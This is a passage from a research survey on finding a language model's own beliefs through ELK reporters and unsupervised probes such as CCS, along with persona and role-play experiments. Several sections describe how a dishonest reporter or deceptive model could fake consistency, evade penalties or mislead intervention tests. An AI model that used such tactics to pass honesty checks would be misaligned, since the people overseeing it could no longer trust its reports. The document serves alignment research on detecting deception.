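**Penalising computation** may favour the translator, because the human simulator has to carry out the person's whole chain of inference to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done. This advantage may grow as the predictor gets larger. The counterexample is that human-style inference may be easy in the training scenes. The simulator then needs only a fixed amount of computation, while the translator may have to use a great many variables just to look up an answer in a predictor with 10¹³ of them. Harder scenes would require more computation from the simulator, but they help only if the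 translator gets them right. Neither reporter could do so if the scene depended on an encrypted message that nobody can decode, for example. Christiano and colleagues find this proposal more hopeful than penalising complexity, since a clever choice of training scenes might give the translator a lasting advantage.

They also try to penalise reporters that depend on the predictor's last steps. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a robber takes the diamond, whereas the simulator needs the finished video. But a reporter could save time by answering "yes" as soon as it is clear that either the diamond will be safe or a person will think so. Suppose a robber first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. It is then clear that a person will think the diamond is safe before it is clear whether the robber will take it, so this reporter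 answers "yes" early and is wrong.

Another penalty applies to reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator is specific to one network, while a simulator needs only the video and so works with any predictor that represents videos in the same way. A dishonest reporter can avoid the penalty by memorising its own predictor and giving nonsense answers for every other. Memorising a large predictor takes little space if the predictor follows simple rules, as a simulation of many atoms obeying the same laws does.

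The proposal closest to CCS with a simplicity preference combines a computation penalty with consistency checks across many scenes. A reporter that simulates a person separately for each scene may give inconsistent answers. Making them consistent requires extra computation to process other scenes too, so honest answers might take the least computation. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a dishonest reporter can always find answers that look consistent, because otherwise consistency would determine the truth by itself. The computation needed to find such answers depends mostly on the person who does the checking, so with a sufficiently complicated predictor, faking consistency could take less computation than translating the predictor's knowledge into honest answers. They describe this argument as far from watertight.

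The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible situations that fit the video. This reporter is much simpler and faster than translating wherever simulating a person is. Its answers depend on the internal state without reporting what the state represents, so that dependence doesn't prove a reporter is honest.

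### The same cost for every direction

The penalties on complexity and computation rely on the assumption that the reporter has to simulate the person itself. But training on human writing already encourages a language model to work out what people would say. If the model stores the result along a direction, a linear probe can read human opinion as easily as truth. The same goes for Alice's opinion and for the combination of "Shed" and the appended answer. With 4,096 weights of 8 bits each, a probe for any of these features takes 32,768 bits and 4,096 multiplications. Both penalties are therefore the same for every feature, so neither can select truth.

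Measuring simplicity from the text instead of the activations would make things worse. A program that checks whether a text ends in "Shed" and whether the answer is "negative" needs only a few lines, while one that classifies film reviews as favourable or not needs many more because it has to interpret the review. Real data contain many patterns that short programs can detect. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, report that unsupervised methods were poor at telling safe computer commands from malicious ones, even with equal numbers of both. They attribute this partly to salient features like the length of the answer. When the data mixed maths problems with political claims, some methods learned to tell maths from politics.

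Requiring that the model use the feature could exclude more candidates. Christiano and colleagues include a similar condition in their informal criteria for knowledge, which require that some feature of the model's computation track the fact and that this be what allows the model to predict well. The combination of "Shed" and the answer might fail this test if it is only a by-product that later layers don't use. Alice's opinion would probably pass, because a model needs it to predict what Alice writes next. The pleasantness of a continuation, which CCS found instead of the right answer in COPA, would probably pass too, because it helps predict the tone of later text.

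A preference for less computation could also guide the choice of layer. Christiano and colleagues compare their penalty on late steps to attaching a reporter at every layer and preferring those that branch off early. Some results on language models support preferring earlier layers. Roger added a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer and found that CCS became much less accurate at the last of GPT-J's 28 layers, but did better with activations from eight layers earlier. Mallen and colleagues found that probes in late layers sometimes followed the model's false output. But the earliest usable layer is not the best one either, because a strong penalty on computation could select one of the early directions that Poulis and colleagues found to reverse when a statement contains "not".

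### Why salience is not simplicity

Scaling up a feature makes it more salient but hardly changes its description length. Stretching a direction tenfold increases the variance along it a hundredfold, but a probe can compensate by dividing its weight by ten, and the new weight takes no longer to write down. A feature can also be salient without being a simple function of the text. Political leaning is hard to define in words, yet most methods tracked it on the LIAR dataset even with a prompt about accuracy.

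CRC-TPC and CCS both favour salient directions, meaning those along which the contrast pairs differ a lot. This is not a preference for simple features, because all directions have the same number of coordinates and neither method measures how complicated a feature is.

Weight decay, the usual substitute for a penalty on complexity, strengthens this tendency. For example, two features might both sort the questions perfectly, a distractor with values of +3 and −3 and truth with values of +1 and −1. To give a probability of about 0.95, the probe needs a score of 3 before the sigmoid. This takes a weight of 1 on the distractor or a weight of 3 on truth. Weight decay penalises the square of the weight, so the penalty is nine times as large for truth as for the distractor, even though each probe uses only one coordinate.

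Rescaling probes so that their scores have equal variance does not necessarily help. Canavan and colleagues tried this when combining many probes and found no improvement. However, in the ensembles built from the directions of greatest variance, salience had already determined which probes were included.

### More than twenty probes with similar accuracy

Preferring simple probes would be more useful if only a few of them worked. Roger tested whether this was the case on GPT-J and UnifiedQA, using only datasets on which a linear probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. Roger trained an ordinary CCS probe, then a second whose direction had to be at right angles to the first, then a third at right angles to both, and so on for 20 rounds. Accuracy declined only slightly. On UnifiedQA, with one probe for all datasets, it fell from 92% in the first round to 91% in the second.

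Roger found that mixtures of these directions often worked as well, in experiments that used older code and were left out of the post. If a mixture can include or exclude each of the 20 directions, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) candidates, and choosing one takes 20 bits of information. The candidates are all linear probes of the same size, so description length cannot be used to choose among them.

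High accuracy is also easier to reach than it seems. Probes with random weights and no training averaged 75% on some easy datasets, partly because the evaluation keeps the better of the two orientations. Probes that did well in training were also not always consistent on new questions. Their test loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that answers 0.4 to everything. Burns replied in the comments that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors, and that accuracy matters more than the loss for a method meant to classify questions.

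Burns's main objection was that 20 directions need not be 20 different features. Suppose that all true statements lie at the point (1, 1, …, 1) and all false ones at (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate is a perfect classifier at right angles to all the others, but they all classify every statement the same way. One of Roger's own experiments gives this objection some support. Deleting the single direction between the average true statement and the average false one reduced the accuracy of both CCS and a probe trained with labels to about 50%. Burns took this as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature.

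Roger's accuracy figures do not show whether it matters which probe the search picks. To find out, one would have to count how often the probes disagree. Two probes with accuracies of 92% and 91% could disagree on as few as 1% of the questions or as many as 17%. The choice does not matter if they hardly ever disagree, but if they disagree often, especially on questions that people cannot answer, choosing the wrong probe means getting those answers wrong.

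### An older result about images

Computer vision has a similar problem. Researchers would like a network to learn a disentangled representation from unlabelled pictures, meaning one with a separate coordinate for each property that varies, such as an object's size or colour. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this is impossible without built-in assumptions about both the models and the data.

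The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with two independent properties, a and b, that both follow the standard bell curve. Define two new quantities:

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

The properties u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve, but each mixes both a and b. A network that uses u and v describes the pictures exactly as well as one that uses a and b, so no one can tell from the pictures alone which pair is the natural one. The theorem covers two or more independent properties and is not limited to bell curves.

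Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods at six settings each, with 50 random seeds on each of seven datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method. They also found no way to identify the good models without labels, even by reusing settings that had worked on another dataset. Farquhar and colleagues call their result about CCS analogous, because in both cases a loss that uses no labels fits the wanted answer and unwanted ones equally well.

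Assumptions about the models make the search settle on a particular solution, and assumptions about the data make that solution the right one. CCS also relies on an assumption about the data, that about half of the claims in the training set are true. Canavan and colleagues found that CCS and CRC-TPC did significantly worse when every solution in the data was correct. Surprisingly, when every solution was incorrect, both methods did as well as with balanced data or better, although normalisation should remove the truth signal in that case too.

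Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that the task can be done in practice, because real data may have a structure that well-chosen assumptions can exploit. They ask researchers to state these assumptions openly.

### The case for relying on a prior

Like other learning methods, CCS needs a prior (a built-in preference among candidates that fit equally well). Even a probe trained with labels needs one, because many rules fit any finite set of labels but disagree on new questions. This is why the human simulator passes its training. Arbitrary labellings with a perfect CCS loss are therefore a serious problem only if the prior fails to favour truth over them.

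Training may lead a language model to represent many facts in a form that is easy to read, because working a fact out once and storing it takes less computation than deriving it again for each prediction. For example, a model that reads about a collapsed bridge can use this fact to predict the traffic, the news coverage and the cost of repairs. Roger found that one CCS probe for all datasets was about as accurate as a separate probe for each, which suggests that the model represents something the tasks have in common. In Mallen and colleagues' fine-tuned models, probes could recover the truth even when the model gave a wrong answer.

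This argument explains why truth might be simple to represent, but not why it would be simpler than human opinion, which is also useful for predicting text. When people are mistaken, a model needs the fact to predict how an experiment turns out, and their opinion to predict what they wrote before they saw the result.

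## Telling the model's own beliefs from those of characters

Burns, who led the work on CCS, expected more than one feature to pass a consistency test. In December 2022 he proposed listing the features that pass and then picking out the one that represents the model's own beliefs. The constraints discussed so far try to rule out every feature except truth, while this plan needs only a short list of features and a way to choose among them.

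### Listing the candidates

Burns had in mind a future language model that knows more than people do. He guessed that the models of 2022 represented roughly what a human would say is true and nothing further, while a superhuman model would also represent what it believes itself. His plan depends on four hypotheses:

1. The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. On an ordinary question, it may be useful to work out whether a statement is true and whether people would think so, but rarely whether Bill Gates would, unless the prompt asks.
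2. A search can find all of these features, perhaps by finding one with a low CCS loss and then looking for another that is uncorrelated with it.
3. One of them is the model's own belief.
4. Choosing between them takes little information and no labels.

Burns supported the third hypothesis with a thought experiment. Suppose a prompt contains very hard questions with correct answers that the model knows and people don't. A good predictor should expect the next answer to be correct too, and the model has to work out what is true to predict it. Truth would then be useful for predicting text, just as sentiment is. Burns gave a 75–80% chance that a superhuman model represents such truths much as current models represent simpler ones, including cases where the model first needs a suitable prompt or a small change in training.

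Burns suggested two ways to choose. One works if the list contains only the model's belief and what a human would say. A researcher can ask questions that people have no idea how to answer. The human feature should then give a probability near 0.5, while the model's own belief should give one near 0 or 1. A commenter objected that people are often confident and wrong, and Burns answered that the researcher can pick questions on which people clearly have no opinion. Those questions would have to stay out of the training set, because the confidence term in CCS pushes the probability for every training question towards 0 or 1.

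The list might also contain what a misaligned AI system would say. Burns supposed that such a system must be aware of its lies to tell them. It lies wherever the two candidates disagree, so those disagreements should be easier to predict from the liar's representations than from the honest ones. This test depends on one candidate being a liar, so it would not detect a character who is sincerely mistaken.

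### What it costs to choose

If k candidates are equally likely to be the right one, choosing among them takes log₂ k bits of outside information. Two candidates take one bit, eight take three, and 1,024 take ten. Burns expected to need one to three bits and thought that needing ten would hardly be worse.

A trusted answer to a yes-no question provides at most one bit, and only if half of the remaining candidates answer "yes". An answer that is right 90% of the time provides at most 0.53 bits, so getting ten bits takes at least 19 such answers. Collecting them takes little work if the candidates disagree on questions people can answer. But if two candidates disagree only on the question the researcher wants answered, labels for other questions can't distinguish them, and the researcher would already need the answer to choose between them.

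Listing the candidate features may be harder than choosing among them. Truth and human opinion agree on most questions. If they agree on 95% of a balanced set, their correlation is 0.9. A search that finds human opinion first and then requires the next feature to be uncorrelated with it would therefore exclude truth. To avoid this, the search would have to use only questions on which the two differ, and nobody can identify those before finding both features.

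The list may also be very long. One commenter imagined a model that stores each of d facts on its own coordinate, with +1 for the fact and −1 for its negation. A probe that weights each coordinate by +1 or −1 gives opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation whichever signs it uses, so there are 2ᵈ perfectly consistent probes. Choosing one takes d bits, one per fact, which is as much work as labelling all the facts by hand. The commenter thought this storage scheme unlikely but expected real networks to store facts in groups, such as claims that Democrats believe and Republicans don't. Even a few hundred groups would give far too many probes to list.

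Another commenter replied that a network's parameters limit how many features it can compute. But CCS looks for directions with low loss, whether or not the network computed them as features.

The first commenter also proposed a way to avoid choosing between probes. To check whether an outcome is bad, the method searches for any consistent and salient probe that separates it from obviously good outcomes, and raises an alarm if one exists. As long as the model's own belief is among the probes, any outcome that the model recognises as bad will raise an alarm. However, false alarms become more common as the number of probes grows. If each probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless outcomes, independently of the others, ten probes raise an alarm on about 10% of them and 1,000 probes on almost all of them.

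Models seem to know little about themselves in particular, so the simpler method of asking the model which feature is its own may be unreliable. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had language models predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as whether they would give in to pushback. The predictions hardly correlated with what the models did (r = 0.04). Showing the models the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Although the study tested predictions about behaviour rather than beliefs, it gives little reason to trust a model's answers about which beliefs are its own.

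### The reply that there are too many believers

Farquhar and colleagues respond to Burns's proposal by doubting that the list would be short, because language models can represent a great many features and the beliefs of other agents are useful for predicting text. For example, knowing the beliefs associated with various political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people helps to predict text on the internet.

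In their commentary on the paper, they add that these believers don't have to be human. A misaligned superintelligent system would probably have a good model of an aligned one. It might also have a model of an agent almost identical to itself that is wrong only about the point in question. This is fairly plausible, because reasoning ordinarily involves imagining what would follow if one were wrong.

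Burns's tests cannot rule out such believers. A simulated superhuman agent would be as confident as the model on hard questions, so questions that humans can't answer would not exclude it. The near-copy believes what it says, so there is no lie to detect. It also agrees with the model on everything except the point at issue, which makes it the worst case in the calculation above.

The two sides differ most over Burns's argument, which was about what a model consistently represents rather than everything it can represent. A model that can work out Bill Gates's opinion when asked may not do so for every statement it reads. Farquhar and colleagues answer that some features, possibly including the model's own knowledge, may appear only under a particular prompt. A list of candidate features made with one prompt could then be short and still omit the model's own knowledge.

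They also polled five of the six contributors and published their credences. They were more than 95% confident that CCS would not directly help to implement alignment strategies, and about 70% confident of the same for unsupervised consistency methods in general. Their evidence on persona features was weaker than they had hoped. They built a dataset of claims that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs and expected CCS to follow the stance, but they mostly got inaccurate probes that disagreed with one another. Most of them still gave 90–95% to their original hypothesis that CCS can find the beliefs of other entities, and one gave 75%.

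They concede it is moderately plausible that a model stores its own knowledge differently from everyone else's. A search would then have to look for that difference rather than for general properties of knowledge, since a very knowledgeable character's knowledge would have those too. They tried but could not think of a way to do this, though they suggest that a detailed understanding of how models recall facts might help.

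Hänni and colleagues proposed studying characters first to find the difference. A researcher could, for example, have a model write as North Korean state news and train a probe with labels for what that outlet would call true. People can supply these labels without knowing the truth, because they only need to know what the outlet says. Doing this for many characters might reveal a common pattern in how the model stores their beliefs, and a feature found by CCS that didn't fit the pattern would be a better candidate for the model's own beliefs. But labels would be hard to find for an imagined superhuman agent, and impossible to find for a near-copy on the one point that matters.

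### Whether there are any beliefs of its own to find

A more basic objection is that the model may have no beliefs of its own to find. A commenter on the DeepMind critique argued that a model trained only to predict human text simulates the people who write it and has no secret knowledge beyond that. On this view, the nearest thing to the model's own belief is a kind of average human opinion, which it computes before adjusting for the biases of a particular author. The commenter would look for this average opinion about halfway through the layers. Further training to behave as one consistent assistant might produce something more like beliefs.

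*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) discusses a related argument by Murray Shanahan, who wrote that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts sequences of words. Shanahan accepts that the model contains knowledge, but only as an encyclopedia does. We might say "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda", but we would not mean it literally.

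Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this argument confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, not for true beliefs, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helps them survive and reproduce. A model could likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein also deny that being trained to predict the next word rules out representing the world. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a given model tracks the truth.

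This reply works against the claim that language models cannot, in principle, have beliefs. It works less well against the commenter, who could accept that a model tracks the truth and still ask whose belief that is, since an average of well-informed authors also tracks the truth fairly well. Training rewards a model for knowing better than a text's authors only where the text records something they could not foresee.

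Burns was less concerned with whose belief a probe finds, as long as people could safely act as though the probe's outputs were true. Farquhar and colleagues reply that the problem remains even for someone who only wants true predictions, because simulated characters may disagree about important predictions and people may not have enough known answers to tell which character is reliable.

### Asking what the model does with a feature

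Consistency tests examine a feature's verdicts, while another kind of test examines whether the model uses them. Levinstein and Herrmann explain the difference with an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can make excellent forecasts by reversing everything the uncle says. These forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares according to what he believes himself. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate verdicts from a model that doesn't use them.

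Their experiments with LLaMA-30B show how a probe can reach a low loss without finding a belief. They trained CCS probes on plain sentences paired with their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The loss was low, but accuracy was only between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probes gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so they had mostly learned to detect "not" despite the normalisation.

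Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four criteria for calling a feature a belief. Each is a matter of degree. A character's feature can meet the first three rather easily:

| Criterion | What it requires | When a character's feature meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | mostly correct verdicts on settled facts that the model should know | the character knows these facts |
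| Coherence | verdicts that respect logic and don't change with rewording | the character is consistent |
| Uniformity | one way of reading the verdicts that works for every subject | the model stores the character's opinions in one format |
| Use | the model relies on the verdicts, as beliefs, to decide what to output | the model is acting as that character, or the character's opinion matters to the output |

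Researchers can apply the accuracy criterion only to settled facts, because they have to know the right answers. Many features match truth on these facts, including what most Westerners believe and what is easy to verify online. Claims like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" might separate these features from truth, but researchers can't use them as tests because there is no agreed answer.

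The most promising criterion for singling out the model's own beliefs is whether the model uses the feature. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. Normally it should choose the umbrella. If a researcher changes the activations so that the feature marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and the model then takes the newspaper, this is evidence that it relies on the feature. The choice of object is a better test than asking the model whether the sentence is true, because the edit might change its answer only by making the word "false" more likely.

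### An intervention that separates two believers

The same kind of edit could show whether a feature holds a belief on which the model acts or one that it attributes to somebody else. Take a story in which Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and Ben moves them to a cupboard while she is out. The model has one candidate feature for where the keys are and another for where Anna thinks they are. A researcher switches one of them at a time and asks three questions. If the features are what they seem to be, the answers should be as follows:

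| Edit | Where will Anna look? | Where are the keys? | Which should you open to get the keys? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | drawer | cupboard | cupboard |
| Anna's belief switched | cupboard | cupboard | cupboard |
| Model's belief switched | drawer | drawer | drawer |

Switching Anna's belief changes only the prediction about Anna, while switching the model's own belief changes what the model reports and recommends. Switching a feature that is accurate but unused, like the investor's forecasts, changes none of the answers. The test needs no label for the feature as a whole, but it needs tasks in which the two beliefs lead to different behaviour.

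Changing a feature and watching the model's answers can fail to show whether the model uses that feature as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein stress that nobody knows the overall procedure by which a model turns beliefs into text. Changing a noun from singular to plural has an obvious effect on the next verb, but the effect of changing a belief depends on the model's goal. An honest model and a deceptive one both use accurate beliefs to produce their answers, but the answers differ. If switching a belief makes a deceptive model's false answer true, a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the feature as a belief.

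A model can also store the same fact in several places and recover it after the edit, so it may use the edited feature even if its answer doesn't change. If the model infers Anna's belief from the facts of the story, changing those facts at an early layer may also change the belief it attributes to her. Hänni and colleagues proposed a small test with invented words. The prompt says that X is a glarg if and only if it is a schmutzel, and then that X is a glarg. A researcher marks the second sentence as false and checks whether the model stops concluding that X is a schmutzel. Hänni thought this would probably not work, because the model may connect the words directly without using the truth of the whole sentence.

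The most serious difficulty is that a model may act on the beliefs of whatever character it is playing. If it answers as Aristotle, Aristotle's beliefs determine both what it says and what it recommends, so the feature that represents them passes the test. A researcher could repeat the test in many roles and keep only features that the model uses in every role. But if each role has its own beliefs and the model always answers in some role, this will rule out every feature.

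### Evidence from stories and conversations

Experiments on false-belief stories suggest that models distinguish their own beliefs from those of characters. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which researchers gave such stories to Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B and trained linear probes on the activations. The models seemed to represent the protagonist's belief separately from the view of a reader who knows everything. Shifting the activations along the probes' directions changed how well the models reasoned about beliefs, even on tasks not used to train the probes, so the models appear to use these features.

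The survey also reports that representations of the all-knowing reader's view changed little with the prompt, while representations of other people's beliefs shifted even with prompt changes that should not matter. This gives some support to the idea that models store characters' beliefs differently. However, the all-knowing view in these stories is what the narrator says, so the stories don't show how a model represents something that it knows and the narrator doesn't.

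*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* gives the main evidence against a fixed feature for the model's own beliefs. The researchers used labelled questions to find a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B. They included prompts that declared an "opposite day" so that the direction would not just follow whatever answer the model was about to give. They then replayed conversations in which the model claimed to be conscious or praised the spiritual power of chakras. The direction still separated right answers from wrong ones on general facts, but it reversed on questions about the conversation's topic. The accuracy of the model's own answers also fell, from 78% to 0% on chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

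In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the probe's verdicts switched back and forth as the model played each side. Stories that were clearly fiction had much less effect. The researchers conclude that the direction changes with the role the model is playing and not with its underlying knowledge. If so, a probe that finds this direction detects what the current speaker treats as fact, at least on the topic of conversation. Steering along a direction sometimes had opposite effects at different stages of a conversation, so it didn't provide a stable reference either. The steering experiments changed activations before the answer, whereas the probes read them afterwards, so the experiments don't establish what the factuality direction itself does.

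### Evidence from historical characters

A larger experiment with historical characters, reported in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), had a different outcome. Llama 3.3 70B played 15 characters, ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each character, the researchers wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that light travels through a luminiferous aether. Because all the statements are false, a probe that tracks truth should score both sets alike, while one that tracks the character's beliefs should score them differently.

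The researchers trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements and scaled its output so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. When prompted with a description of the character, the model identified itself as that character in every test, but the prompt barely changed what it represented as true. The researchers also tried deeper forms of training. Ordinary fine-tuning used 300 answers in the character's voice. Character training taught the model a written description of the character's outlook and had it reflect on itself as that character. For comparison, they included emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more broadly.

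| Training | Rise in truth score of false claims | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row covers different claims, and the rise of 0.28 is for those that deny or endorse historical atrocities. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model spoke like Darwin but usually gave up Darwin's false beliefs when challenged, often without leaving the role. It defended true statements from the same era 65% of the time. After character training, it was also 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern truths that the character would have rejected.

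Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate statements a character would believe from those it would reject. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. So the model represents the character's beliefs, but in these experiments the truth probe did not simply measure them. Roles still had a small effect on the truth probe's scores. Under both prompting and ordinary fine-tuning, false statements that the character would have believed scored higher relative to the other false statements, for all 15 personas.

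It is not clear why the factuality direction reversed in Gemma but hardly moved here. The position of the statements probably doesn't explain it. Sturgeon and colleagues put them in the user's turn, but scoring them in the model's turn made little difference. A possible explanation is that in the conversations with Gemma, the model made explicit claims about the topic of the test questions, whereas the prompt for Darwin described him and left the model to infer his views on each statement. Giving the same model both kinds of context would test this explanation.

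The experiment with historical characters also used labels, so it did not test CCS. And educated people today accept all of its true statements, so a feature for modern consensus would have been no more affected by Darwin's opinions than a feature for the model's own beliefs. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need questions on which the model knows better than the consensus, and a way to check that it does.
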